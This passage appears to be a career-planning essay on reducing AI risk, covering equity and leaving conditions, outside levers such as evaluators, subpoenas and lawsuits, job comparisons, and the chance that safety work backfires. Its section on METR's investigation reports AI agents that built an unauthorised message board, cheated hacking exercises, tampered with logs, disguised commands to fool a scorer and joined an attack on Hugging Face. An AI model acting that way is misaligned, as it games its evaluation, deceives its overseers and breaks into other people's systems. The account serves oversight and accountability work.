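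The two friends should understand AI risk and have no financial interest in the company, since her own judgement may have shifted by then. She should also adapt her conditions to the company. If she is one of only ten people there who worry about AI risk, a broken promise about computing power may be a reason to stay and contest it, whereas she loses less by leaving if 200 others would carry on the same work.

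None of this helps if she can't afford to leave. Suppose her offer includes $400,000 in shares over four years, with the first $100,000 due at the end of the first year. If a condition for leaving is met after ten months, leaving immediately will cost her that $100,000. Coxon faced a similar choice. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he resigned two months before his stock options would have vested. That made it harder to accuse him of acting for money. The planner can make leaving easier by treating shares she hasn't received as worth nothing, living on less than her salary, and saving a year's expenses before she takes on a larger mortgage.

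Shares she already owns can influence her too. If she holds $500,000 worth and a long pause would cut the price by 30%, arguing for the pause could cost her $150,000. Carlsmith plans to keep his finances comfortable even if Anthropic's shares lose value, though he accepts that some of the incentive will remain. Selling shares when the rules allow would reduce the incentive. It could also help her get her next job, because a government or independent evaluator may be wary of hiring someone with a stake in a company it has to judge.

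She should also decide how she would leave. Resigning quietly keeps more relationships intact, while a public statement might influence people outside the company. If she thinks she has evidence of serious wrongdoing, she should see a lawyer with experience of whistleblowing before she copies a document or talks to a journalist.

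## Influencing the decisions from outside the companies

Most people who want to lower the risk from AI will never work at a frontier AI company. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 6,600 jobs between them, and competition for them was fierce. But outsiders don't have to persuade many people. Geoffrey Irving, who has done safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that fewer than ten people could slow AI development if they all agreed to. He meant company chief executives, the leaders of a couple of countries and perhaps some people in China.

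A planner is unlikely to get a meeting with any of them. She has to work through something they already respond to, such as a test result, a subpoena or a large customer. The times in this table are rough guesses:

| Mechanism | Who can use it | Time to a first result | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research a company can adopt | Researchers, engineers, founders | Months to a few years | Someone inside who wants it and can install it cheaply |
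| Testing and publishing findings | Evaluators, government institutes, academics | Weeks to months | Access to models and records, and freedom to publish |
| Law and enforcement | Legislators and their staff, civil servants, attorneys general, people a company has harmed | Weeks for a subpoena, years for a judgment | Legal powers, evidence, political support |
| Money and purchasing | Investors, suppliers, large customers, insurers | One funding round or contract | Being hard to replace |
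| Talent | Sought-after candidates, teachers, people who run training programmes | Weeks for a candidate, years for a programme | Companies competing for the same people |
| Public pressure | Campaigners, journalists, respected experts | Days to years | A specific demand, and someone with the power to meet it |

One mechanism can lead to another. An evaluator's report may become evidence in a lawsuit, and a voluntary standard may become a condition of a government contract. But it matters who writes the standard. AI companies fund and lead the Frontier Model Forum, which develops shared safety practices, so the Forum has little reason to recommend anything that would heavily burden its members.

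### Research that companies can use

A tool for monitoring AI agents doesn't lower the risk until somebody runs it on real agents. An outside researcher should therefore ask a company's engineers what would stop them from installing it, preferably before she builds it. Working closely with the engineers makes them more likely to use the tool, but it may also make her reluctant to criticise the company in public.

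Irving was chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) until 2026. AISI began studying AI control, meaning ways to keep a misaligned system in check, before any company had defences to study, so its researchers had to invent their own and attack them in simulated contests. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI*, his post about leaving, that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors of this kind. He doesn't say AISI's work caused this, and other groups were studying the same problem.

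Irving once thought that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He now calls that a "bad take". Some experiments are easiest to do there, including those that need full-scale training or complete access to a frontier model's internals. But he thinks company researchers come to treat these experiments as the important part of the field and neglect other strategies, partly because of groupthink.

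### METR's six days at OpenAI

Outsiders rarely read a company's internal records. METR did in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which each agent must capture a hidden "flag". One agent decided that its task had no legitimate solution and set up an unauthorised message board. Within about four hours, agents using the board had a cheat that could produce the flag for any task.

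They also wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated, so they spent days trying to disguise the cheating. They tampered with logs and learned to pretend to run one command while running another. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to find out how the scorer worked.

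Three investigators spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints part of METR's text. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They chose how to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and judged what the agents were trying to do. METR's reputation made its involvement worth having, and its policy was to refuse payment for such work. A fourth investigator might have found more in the transcripts, but probably couldn't have widened the investigation's scope, because OpenAI decided what they could look at.

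That narrow scope covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its plans to fix them, and the continued break-in to its own systems after 13 July. The investigators couldn't run experiments on the main model involved, because OpenAI had locked it away. They also had so little time that they relied on other AI models to read the transcripts, mainly one that had played a small part in the attack. In one case the AI's analysis played down plainly malicious behaviour, and the investigators had to correct it.

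METR states in the report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. Some readers still refused to call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could redact the report and decline to invite METR back. The findings about that week seem credible, but OpenAI chose the week, so anyone joining an evaluator should ask who decides what it investigates.

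The report's effects are harder to judge. OpenAI drew on METR's investigation in its own account of the incident. However, Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already announced it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems. That was the week before METR published, so the published report can't have caused the slowdown, although OpenAI's managers may have heard some of the findings earlier. METR did give people outside OpenAI a detailed account that the company hadn't written.

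### Testing from inside a government

AISI also tests companies' models, and it has some advantages over a nonprofit evaluator. Irving told Reed that AISI is close to policymakers and to national security officials, who know things about the risks that outsiders don't. Other governments also listen to it. They took research by METR or Apollo, another evaluator, more seriously when AISI showed it to them alongside its own than they would have if METR and Apollo had approached them directly.

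Much of this influence is invisible from outside, so the evidence for it is mostly Irving's word. His one specific example is from his first few days at AISI, when colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. The promises would have existed without him, but he made them more accurate, which he could do only because AISI had a place in the negotiations. He also says that AISI's test results for Anthropic's Mythos model attracted wide attention in the British government and abroad.

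The AI Security Institute (AISI) doesn't seem to be short of staff in general. Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes AISI's growth from dozens of people to hundreds in about two years. AISI is more likely to be short of senior people. In his post, Irving asks experienced research directors to come and do his job, and the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit, has hired AISI's strategy principal as its chief executive. In October 2026 AISI's job board listed eight openings, but four of them, including Research Director, only invited expressions of interest. That could mean AISI would hire the right person at any time, or that it had no funded vacancy, so a candidate should ask which is true before planning a move to London.

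### What a subpoena adds

METR could see only what OpenAI agreed to show it, whereas an attorney general can demand documents. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states wrote to the company on 4 August, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August. California opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The lawsuit came less than four months after the disclosure, which is faster than most laws pass.

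The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew certain models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. During the investigation, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

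A subpoena doesn't guarantee a useful answer, though. The state says OpenAI responded with public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, calls this an accusation of stonewalling. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has found, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The court hasn't decided who is right.

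California wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its main company. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which wouldn't change any frontier company's plans. If it counted a million misled users instead, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations and orders to change how OpenAI operates. An order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably lower the risk more than a fine.

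Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, could decide to sue, but the complaint also names eight lawyers on his staff, five of them deputies without a supervisory title. How well they understand the technology will affect which orders they ask for. The team is small enough that one more good lawyer, or an adviser who can explain how a testing environment fails, could make a noticeable difference. Public statements by people outside the office can also become part of a legal argument. The complaint quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

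Lawsuits have to fit existing law, and neither California nor Florida can sue a company simply for raising the risk of human extinction. California is relying on rules against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Florida's Attorney General had already sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, mainly over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to users, including children. A lawyer who wants to reduce extinction risk has to find a more ordinary legal violation, such as a false statement about safeguards, where the remedy would also make the company safer.

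### Money, staff and public opinion

Investors could once buy influence cheaply. Coefficient Giving gave OpenAI $30 million in OpenAI's early years and could nominate a member of the board that later failed to remove Altman. In 2025 investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $500 billion, so the same $30 million would have bought 0.006% of the company. Few people planning a career can gain influence this way now unless they work for a very large investor.

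Suppliers have more influence when a company can't easily replace them. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and supplying OpenAI with computing power helped Microsoft get a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board. Someone who already negotiates contracts for such a supplier may have more influence there than as a new AI policy researcher. Large customers can also set conditions, but they won't necessarily ask for more caution. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon objected to the company's restrictions.

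Insurers could refuse to cover a company's directors until somebody has certified its models. This would work best for ordinary losses, such as damage from a hacking incident. Insurers have no financial reason to price the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim.

A sought-after candidate can influence a company by explaining why she turned it down. A training programme takes years to have an effect, and its founders can't control where their graduates go, so some will probably work on making models more capable.

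Almost anyone can help apply public pressure, but that makes it hard to tell what one person added. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes a coalition of over 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups. In May the coalition asked Bonta to revisit the deal that had let OpenAI restructure as a for-profit company. Bonta sued six months later, but over the hacking, so the suit isn't evidence that the coalition succeeded. Still, the coalition made a specific request to the official with the power to grant it, unlike a campaign that simply tells "the AI industry" to be responsible.

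### A rare senior post or one of many similar jobs

Reed asked Irving whether safety researchers at AI companies were wrong to work there. Irving said that, on the margin, they were, and that many of them should join governments or nonprofits. So many safety researchers already work at the companies that one more adds relatively little. He said it would probably be bad if they all left at once, but nobody is making that decision for all of them.

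Irving expects researchers to object that they have a particular agenda nobody else is pursuing. He thinks they should "blur" their self-image a bit, because a safety researcher can advise officials on many topics and her company would probably continue some of her work. By the same argument, Irving's own departure was a loss to AISI. He left for family reasons and co-founded a nonprofit called Resolution, which studies how to align superintelligence. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, Resolution is hiring engineers, mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists, so he has an interest in persuading people to leave the companies.

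Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, has emphasised a different scarce job, research management, which he identifies as a substantial bottleneck in 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026). On the podcast Into AI Safety, he uses the word "amplifiers" for managers with enough technical background to make a research team more productive. Kidd also advises or sits on the boards of several organisations that train or support people entering the field, so he sees many candidates, but he too benefits when people follow his advice.

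Irving's argument is about where experienced researchers should work, while Kidd's is about which skills are missing, and both could be right. They matter differently to different people, as an example with invented numbers shows. A research director at a government institute achieves 10 units a year. Without her, the post would stay empty for six months, and then go to someone who achieves 8. The other two rows work the same way, and the gain covers two years:

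| Post | Her value per year | What happens without her | Gain over two years | Her chance of getting it | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research director, government institute | 10 | Empty for six months, then 8 per year | 8.0 | 2% | 0.16 |
| Research manager, nonprofit | 5 | Empty for nine months, then 4 per year | 5.0 | 20% | 1.00 |
| Safety researcher, AI company | 4 | Someone else starts at once, at 3.6 per year | 0.8 | 10% | 0.08 |

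This planner should prepare to be a research manager, even though the director's post has by far the largest gain. The director's post would be the better choice only if her chance of getting it were above 12.5%. Someone with Irving's experience might have a 70% chance, which would make the post worth 5.6, more than the manager's job would be worth even at 100%. Irving's advice is therefore strongest for the few hundred people who could plausibly do a job like his. Most others should give more weight to Kidd's.

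### Donating or doing the work

A planner who can't find a useful job outside the companies could keep her current job and donate. Whether donating is better depends on what the organisations she would support are short of. After interviewing Todd in May 2026, the host of The Cognitive Revolution concluded that ambitious projects had plenty of funding. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that the field probably needs more leaders, though it warns that many available sources are outdated or unreliable.

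Job advertisements also support this. Whoever is hired as OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* will have to identify organisations that should exist and find people to build them. A funder that already had many excellent proposals would have less need for this.

Staff at AI companies may add a lot to the funding for reducing AI risk. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, and employees will be able to sell some of theirs. We can only guess how much they will give away, but if 500 of them each gave $1 million a year to reduce AI risk, the 30 to 60 people who now distribute most of the field's grants would each have another $8 million to $17 million a year to distribute. That would make good grantmakers and founders more valuable, and an ordinary donor's $10,000 less so. But these donations would depend on the price of AI companies' shares, so they might shrink just when a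 pause in AI development had begun and safety researchers had the most to do.

Whether an individual should donate to an employer or work there often depends on how easily the employer can fill the post. Suppose the planner earns $160,000 at her software company and could donate $30,000 a year to an evaluator, enough to fund a fifth of a $150,000 post like hers. If the evaluator has a runner-up who is 90% as good and could start immediately, taking the job would add only a tenth of a post, so she should donate. If the evaluator would otherwise need six months to find anyone, taking the job would add more than half a post in the first year. Her donation would do little in that case, because the evaluator already has money for a post it can't fill. She can find out which case applies by asking the evaluator about its last two vacancies.

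Money from independent donors is still valuable where other money would create a conflict of interest. The OpenAI Foundation plans to fund independent testing, but it is also a defendant in California's lawsuit, and an evaluator might not want to depend on it. METR refused payment from OpenAI, but it used around $400,000 worth of OpenAI's AI models, at list prices, to analyse the transcripts. A fund that paid for computing in future investigations would make investigators a little less dependent on the company they investigate. Small donors can also pay for short contracts for newcomers like Marais, who can't work unpaid for months. Someone looking for a better job could reasonably give $3,000 for one of these contracts in the meantime.

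### A company, an evaluator or a legislature

The planner now has three offers. She could manage projects for a company's alignment team, take a permanent job at the evaluator, or advise a state legislator on technology.

| | Company | Evaluator | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Sees models and plans early, if other teams tell hers | Sees what companies agree to show it | Relies mostly on published documents, witnesses and what companies volunteer |
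| Independence | Her pay, shares and confidentiality agreement tie her to the company | Can publish criticism, but needs companies to invite it back | Can criticise companies freely, but works for a politician who needs votes |
| Speed | Days, if her team has a say | Weeks: METR published about six weeks after the attack | Months to pass a bill, and longer before it takes effect |
| Replaceability | High, because many people want the job | Lower, because few managers also know the field | Varies: many people want the job, but few can explain AI testing |

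Access and independence pull in opposite directions, and she needs some of each. Suppose a company is about to release a model despite a worrying test result. For each job, she estimates the chance that she would learn of the problem in time, the chance that she could then tell somebody able to act, and the share of this that wouldn't have happened anyway. The figures are invented:

| | Company | Evaluator | Legislature |
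|---|---|---|---|
| Learns of the problem in time | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| Can tell somebody able to act | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Would not have happened anyway | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Product | 3.6% | 9.0% | 1.8% |

The evaluator job is much better for a single release. But a law applies to every company and every later model, so the legislative job is better if she expects her work on a bill to matter for more than five such releases. She would need to be fairly confident that the bill will pass and take effect before the releases that worry her. Given the November forecasts, that is a lot to assume when the legislature hasn't begun drafting.

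The evaluator job's advantage depends on the companies continuing to cooperate. If they became more secretive and her chance of learning about the problem fell from 30% to 12%, the job would be no better than the one at the company. If Congress required embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposes, her chance might rise to 60% and the product to 18%. Before she accepts, she should ask the evaluator how many companies have given it access in the past year, whether any have refused to renew it, and what it could still publish if they all refused.

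## Checking whether the work could do nothing or do harm

The estimates so far have counted only benefits, apart from the danger of speeding up AI by working at a company. They assume that any change the planner makes to a decision is for the better. But her work could look successful but achieve nothing, or it could raise the risk she wants to lower.

Hidden failure is work that has funding, users or citations but does not reduce the risk, without its authors noticing. Sign uncertainty is not knowing whether an action makes the outcome better or worse. (The "sign" is the plus or minus in front of the effect.)

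### Failure that looks like success

Luc Brinkman, founder of the AI safety course provider Lens Academy, co-wrote *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), which describes three causes of failure. A team can work on the wrong problem, for example by studying whether AI treats people fairly when the main danger is misalignment. It can choose the wrong solution, such as interpretability research that is new and clever but doesn't help anyone make a model safer. Or it can carry out a good idea badly.

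An earlier post in the same series, *Two Skillsets You Need to Launch an Impactful AI Safety Project* (2026), gives a rough formula for impact, which is adoption (how much people use the work) multiplied by effectiveness (how much good each use does). A team can easily tell when nobody uses its tool, but it is much harder to tell when a popular tool does no good, because nobody can observe a small change in the risk of extinction. If effectiveness is negative, the harm grows with adoption.

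A business also needs adoption, but it can tell whether it is succeeding by whether customers keep paying. The June post concludes that achieving impact is harder than making a profit. One reader replied that far more people are trying to get rich than to reduce risk, so there is less competition for good ways to reduce risk. Less competition makes a useful project easier to find, but it doesn't help a team tell whether its project is useful.

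Brinkman promised a general post on measuring impact, but the one he has published since is for people who make videos. *Stop chasing views* multiplies the number of views by the impact per view, and counts only what viewers do that they wouldn't have done otherwise. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* gives the example of Siliconversations, a little-known YouTube channel that showed viewers in May 2025 how to email their representatives about AI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A video with a million views and no request might have produced fewer. But an email is also only a form of adoption, and the figures don't include what any representative did after reading one.

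The opposite mistake is to dismiss work because nobody can count its effects. *Illegible impact is still impact* argues that some work does good even though people can't measure the effect or agree on how it happened. Irving's correction of the technical wording in the Seoul commitments may be an example. A planner who accepted only countable results would rule out much government work. She can instead ask for weaker evidence, such as one official who can explain what they did differently because of her.

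### How safety work can backfire

In October 2025, Holden Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, discussed sign uncertainty (not knowing whether work will help or harm) with Rob Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Suppose a researcher finds a promising way to stop AI systems from scheming against their makers. Karnofsky pointed out that other people might adopt it and drop a different approach that would have worked. It might also give companies a false sense of security or, if it worked well, help a small group of people use obedient AI to seize power. Safety staff can also do harm just by annoying the wrong person.

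Sometimes reducing one risk increases another. Fewer AI projects under tighter control would probably make an AI takeover less likely, but spreading AI widely makes it harder for one group of people to take over. Karnofsky thinks almost any policy work pushes the world toward either tighter control or wider spread, so its chance of doing harm approaches 50%.

*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* suggests that Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI may have increased the risk of extinction by helping to build the company. The grant also gave the funder influence over OpenAI's board. To judge whether the grant did harm, we would need to know whether OpenAI could have raised the money elsewhere and what its board would have done without the funder's nominee.

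### What a small edge is worth

The June post opens by saying that Karnofsky sees a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. This paraphrases the interview, in which he said he thought the odds for effects on the whole long-run future were "worse than 51/49", and that the more people learn, the closer to 50% they will get. Wiblin suggested that if people looked back in 20 to 50 years, the odds for work such as improving security might be more like 60/40, provided the work had any effect at all. Karnofsky mostly agreed that such odds become more reasonable as the aim gets smaller.

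The difference between 51% and 60% is larger than it looks. Suppose the possible gain and the possible loss are the same size, and *p* is the chance of helping:

Expected net effect = gross effect × (*p* − (1 − *p*)) = gross effect × (2*p* − 1)

A 51% chance of helping therefore leaves 2% of the gross effect, and a 60% chance leaves 20%. This can remove the whole advantage of a bold plan over a modest one, as these invented figures show:

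| Option | Gross effect | Chance of helping | Expected net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold: help to design a single national AI project | 100 | 51% | 2 |
| Modest: help a company fix a known flaw in its release tests | 10 | 60% | 2 |

The two options are equally good, even though the bold one has ten times the gross effect. If the bold option's chance of helping were 52%, it would be twice as good as the modest one, and at 50% it would be worth nothing. Nobody can estimate the chance that precisely. To distinguish a 51% success rate from 50% with ordinary statistical confidence, the planner would need to know how about 10,000 similar projects turned out. About 100 would be enough to distinguish 60% from 50%.

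Someone with a bold plan should usually try to make it more likely to help before making it larger. If the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, raising the chance of helping from 51% to 55% multiplies the expected effect by five, as much as making the project five times larger would. But the possible harm may be larger than the possible benefit. If it is one and a half times as large, a 60% chance of helping gives an expected effect of zero.

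The planner's estimate for the testing job, a reduction in risk of 7.5 in a million, assumed that a waiting period would help. If the chance of helping is 60%, the estimate falls to 1.5 in a million, and the expected number of lives saved falls from 60,000 to 12,000. If the chance is 51%, the number of lives falls to 1,200. The 60% chance is more reasonable here because the estimate concerns people alive today, whereas Karnofsky's odds were about the whole future.

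Karnofsky still thinks AI is probably the most important problem to work on, but not by orders of magnitude. He wouldn't want someone to give up an incredible opportunity in global poverty or farm animal welfare for mediocre AI work they disliked.

Uncertainty about whether work helps or harms is also less of a problem for the whole field than for one person. Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all the work on AI safety would be only 51% likely to help, and Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better, because individual errors partly cancel out. If 2,500 people each had an independent 51% chance of helping, and all their effects were the same size, their combined effect would be positive about 84% of the time. But people in the same field often make the same mistakes. For example, if everyone relies on one monitoring method, it can fail for all of them at once.

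### Whether anyone can estimate long-run effects

Jesse Clifton had a more radical doubt, and in 2025 he stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to reduce s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), he explains that he had become increasingly convinced that people are "clueless" about whether this work raises or lowers the total suffering they should expect. The center's other conceptual researchers had come to a similar view, but the remaining staff and the board hadn't, and the center continued under new leaders. Clifton moved partly into grantmaking for animal welfare, though he wasn't confident that this avoided the same problem.

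The June post describes Clifton's reasons as similar to Karnofsky's, but they lead to different advice. Someone who sees a 51% chance of helping has a small reason to go ahead, while someone who is clueless in Clifton's sense has no estimate to act on. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* recommends spreading effort across several causes. A reader asked which of the two positions it took, because only the first would support that advice. The reply was that its position was closer to the second, which might favour work with short chains of cause and effect, such as caring for one's family or local animals.

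Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the center's conceptual researchers, gives the fullest version of the argument. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, considers impartial altruism, which counts everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live. The argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to believe that a far better reasoner with the same evidence would expect it to have better total consequences.
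2. If the person's understanding of those consequences is too coarse, she can't say which action the better reasoner would favour.
3. Everyone's understanding of consequences across the whole future is that coarse.

If all three are true, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other. DiGiovanni represents this ignorance with a range. Suppose that, under all the assumptions the planner finds reasonable, a plan's value compared with doing nothing runs from −50 to +60. Picking the midpoint of +5 would be arbitrary. Adding a guaranteed benefit of 1 wouldn't determine whether the plan is better than doing nothing, since the range would still run from −49 to +61. If the planner had thought the plan was exactly neutral, the extra 1 would have been enough to make it worth doing.

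One reply is that unforeseeable effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether these effects are good or bad overall is no evidence that they balance exactly. Another reply is that people's judgement only has to be slightly better than chance. *Why existing approaches to cause prioritization are not robust to unawareness*, an earlier part of DiGiovanni's work, objects that people have extremely weak evidence about which effects of their actions will outweigh the rest, and have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of whether an action helps or harms.

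*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* rejects the conclusion directly. We can reasonably expect that starting a nuclear war would make the world worse, and we should be more confident of that than of all three premises together. DiGiovanni responds to examples like this by saying that other values, such as compassion, can still guide our actions. But a judge quoted in *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* pointed out that any plausible morality has to compare some consequences, since it is better to save two drowning children than one. Someone who relies on ordinary morality has to explain why cluelessness doesn't affect those comparisons too.

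Switching to charity with faster results may not avoid the problem. In *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), one person argued that giving 10% of one's income to very poor people is clearly better than spending it on a holiday. Another replied that the money might increase factory farming, or slightly speed up human progress and so increase the risk from AI. If this reply is sound, it gives the planner no impartial reason to leave AI work for global health.

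A commenter on DiGiovanni's summary concluded that she might as well do what she already planned to do, because the argument gives no reason to prefer any alternative. DiGiovanni disagrees, since other values could then decide between the options. He adds that people who admit they have no estimate will be more open to a better idea.

Seventy-six essays competed in August 2026 to answer the argument. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that the judges gave Elliott Thornley first place but didn't significantly change their minds, and withheld an extra prize of up to $50,000. Two of the three judges, Clifton and DiGiovanni, defend the argument, so this is weak evidence that it is right, but it does suggest that nobody has found a reply its defenders accept.

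The third premise seems least convincing when a person's aims are limited. Engineers can test whether a monitoring system catches an AI agent that tries to copy itself. The planner can't know whether the next billion years will go better because of her, but she can reasonably try to protect people living today from being killed or permanently losing control of their future. If she limits her aims this way, she shouldn't use the vast number of possible future people to justify a bold plan, because she has given up estimating what would happen to them.

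### Five checks on one project

The planner's memo for Congress on what counts as a "significantly more capable" model looks harmless, so it is a good project to check. She begins by writing out how it is supposed to lower the risk. The figures are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have worked:

| Step | Chance | Would she notice if it failed? |
|---|---|---|
| She finishes an accurate memo in time | 90% | Yes |
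| Congressional staff use it | 30% | Yes, if she asks them |
| Congress passes a waiting period with one of her definitions | 5% | Yes |
| The definition catches the models that matter and the wait makes them safer | 40% | Perhaps not for years |

The first three steps, which cover adoption, have a 1.35% chance of all succeeding. The last step covers effectiveness. Congress is the least likely to cooperate, but she marks the definition as the weakest link because it could fail without anyone noticing. She thinks a failed definition would probably make no difference, but she sees a 25% chance that the definition will do harm, because companies will find a loophole while Congress believes it has solved the problem. If the gains and losses are equal in size, subtracting that 25% from the 40% chance that the definition works leaves 15% of the gross effect.

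Next she looks for critics from other camps. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk have built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths. Her friends in the field may share her blind spots, so she sends the memo to a campaigner who wants a complete pause and a law professor who distrusts new federal powers. She asks each how it is most likely to make things worse. The professor notices that a company could split one large advance into four small ones, none of which would count as significant.

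She rewrites the definition to compare each new model with the one the company was using six months earlier. She now sees a 50% chance that the definition helps and a 15% chance that it does harm, which leaves 35% of the gross effect. The correction makes the memo more than twice as valuable. Persuading twice as many staff to use the original version would have added less value, because it would have doubled the possible harm along with the possible benefit.

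Before she sends the memo to Congress, she writes down what would show that it had failed. It has failed on adoption if neither office has used a definition in a draft or a hearing by the end of April. It has failed on effectiveness if the definition would have missed any of the three past models that outside evaluators found most dangerous, however much the staff like it. She needs to set these tests early because she will want the memo to succeed. *Two Skillsets You Need to Launch an Impactful AI Safety Project* warns that people may be so afraid of contributing to a catastrophe that they never honestly consider whether they are. It suggests picturing the bad outcome and coming to terms with it before judging how likely it is.

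She also prefers steps she can reverse. She shows two offices a draft before she publishes anything, since she can correct a draft in a day but may never get a law amended. She considers suggesting that the definition expire after two years, but Karnofsky warns that keeping options open isn't neutral in policy, because nobody knows who will be in power to use them. A later Congress might replace the definition with a better one, or let the whole waiting period lapse. She recommends a compulsory review instead, with the definition staying in force until Congress agrees on a new one.

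Finally, she asks whether others have held back from doing the same thing. Suppose ten groups could each publish something harmful, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. There is a 65% chance that at least one will publish it. This is called the unilateralist's curse. When anyone can act alone, the person most likely to act is the one who most overestimates the benefits.

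She writes to three evaluators. Two say they never had time to compare definitions, which is no reason for her to stop. The third drafted a similar memo but kept it private, because its appendix described the tests in enough detail for companies to train their models to pass them. She leaves those details out of her memo. If all three had objected to publishing any definition, she should have dropped the project unless she could show them what they had missed.

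### How far to defer to experts

The planner could check the professor's and the evaluator's reasons herself, but she can't always do this when experts disagree. In the interview, Karnofsky said humanity will probably avoid disaster even if it handles AI very badly, so he values modest safeguards that several companies might copy. Others, particularly people associated with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, think partial measures achieve almost nothing until safety passes a high threshold. Karnofsky said he had tried hard to understand this view and failed, so the planner is unlikely to settle the dispute quickly.

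When experts disagree about her project, she may not have to find out who is right, because she can average their views as she would forecasts. If one expert values the project at 10 and the other at 0, the average is 5 and she can go ahead. If the second expert values it at −10, the average is zero, and finding out who is right may be worth more than starting the project. She should ask whether the experts disagree about how much her work would help or about whether it would do harm.

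Choosing the more reliable expert is also difficult. *Knowledge about skepticism* (2026), a philosophy paper, accepts that beginners can learn from experts but argues that the criteria we use to choose between experts depend on further trust. For example, someone who picks the forecaster with the best record still has to trust whoever kept the record. Agreement among experts can also mislead, since five experts who learned the argument from the same colleague provide little more evidence than one.

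Brinkman accepts that newcomers must partly defer to others. But he cites another writer's point that people who borrow an opinion don't get the reasoning behind it, so they can't use it well or revise it correctly when the evidence changes. The planner can reasonably borrow a forecast of AI progress or an engineer's judgement about whether a test works. But she should understand for herself why her project would help and how it could do harm, because she will have to notice if either changes.

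When informed people disagree, she can continue with small, reversible steps. Before an irreversible one, she should give more weight to a specific warning from someone who knows the subject than to general praise from several people. If she has several good options and nobody can show that one is better, Karnofsky advises choosing by personal fit and by which work she has the most energy for.

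## Testing, writing and revising the plan

Choosing by personal fit works only if the planner knows what suits her, and most newcomers don't. She can find out by trying the work, starting with tests that take a few hours and moving to longer ones only if the shorter ones go well.

| Test | Time | What she can learn | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with five people who do the job | 5 hours | What fills an ordinary week, and what help they lack | Most of that week would bore her, or she can't get the skills they need in time |
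| A weekend project | 15 hours | Whether she can finish a small version and wants to make another | She has put it off for three weekends |
| A month's trial | 160 hours | Whether someone in the field will use what she makes | They wouldn't use it even after one round of corrections |
| A fellowship | Ten weeks to two years | How she does under supervision, beside people who want the same jobs | Her supervisor wouldn't recommend her for this kind of work |

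In the conversations she can ask what she should do next to be in the best possible position to get this job in three months, a question Todd suggested in his May interview with 80,000 Hours. A fellowship takes the longest but is usually paid. The autumn 2026 programme at MATS lasted ten weeks and paid $5,000 a month plus housing.

She should fill in the last column before each test, because after a disappointing month she could think of an excuse for almost any result. She should stop testing when no result could change what she does next.

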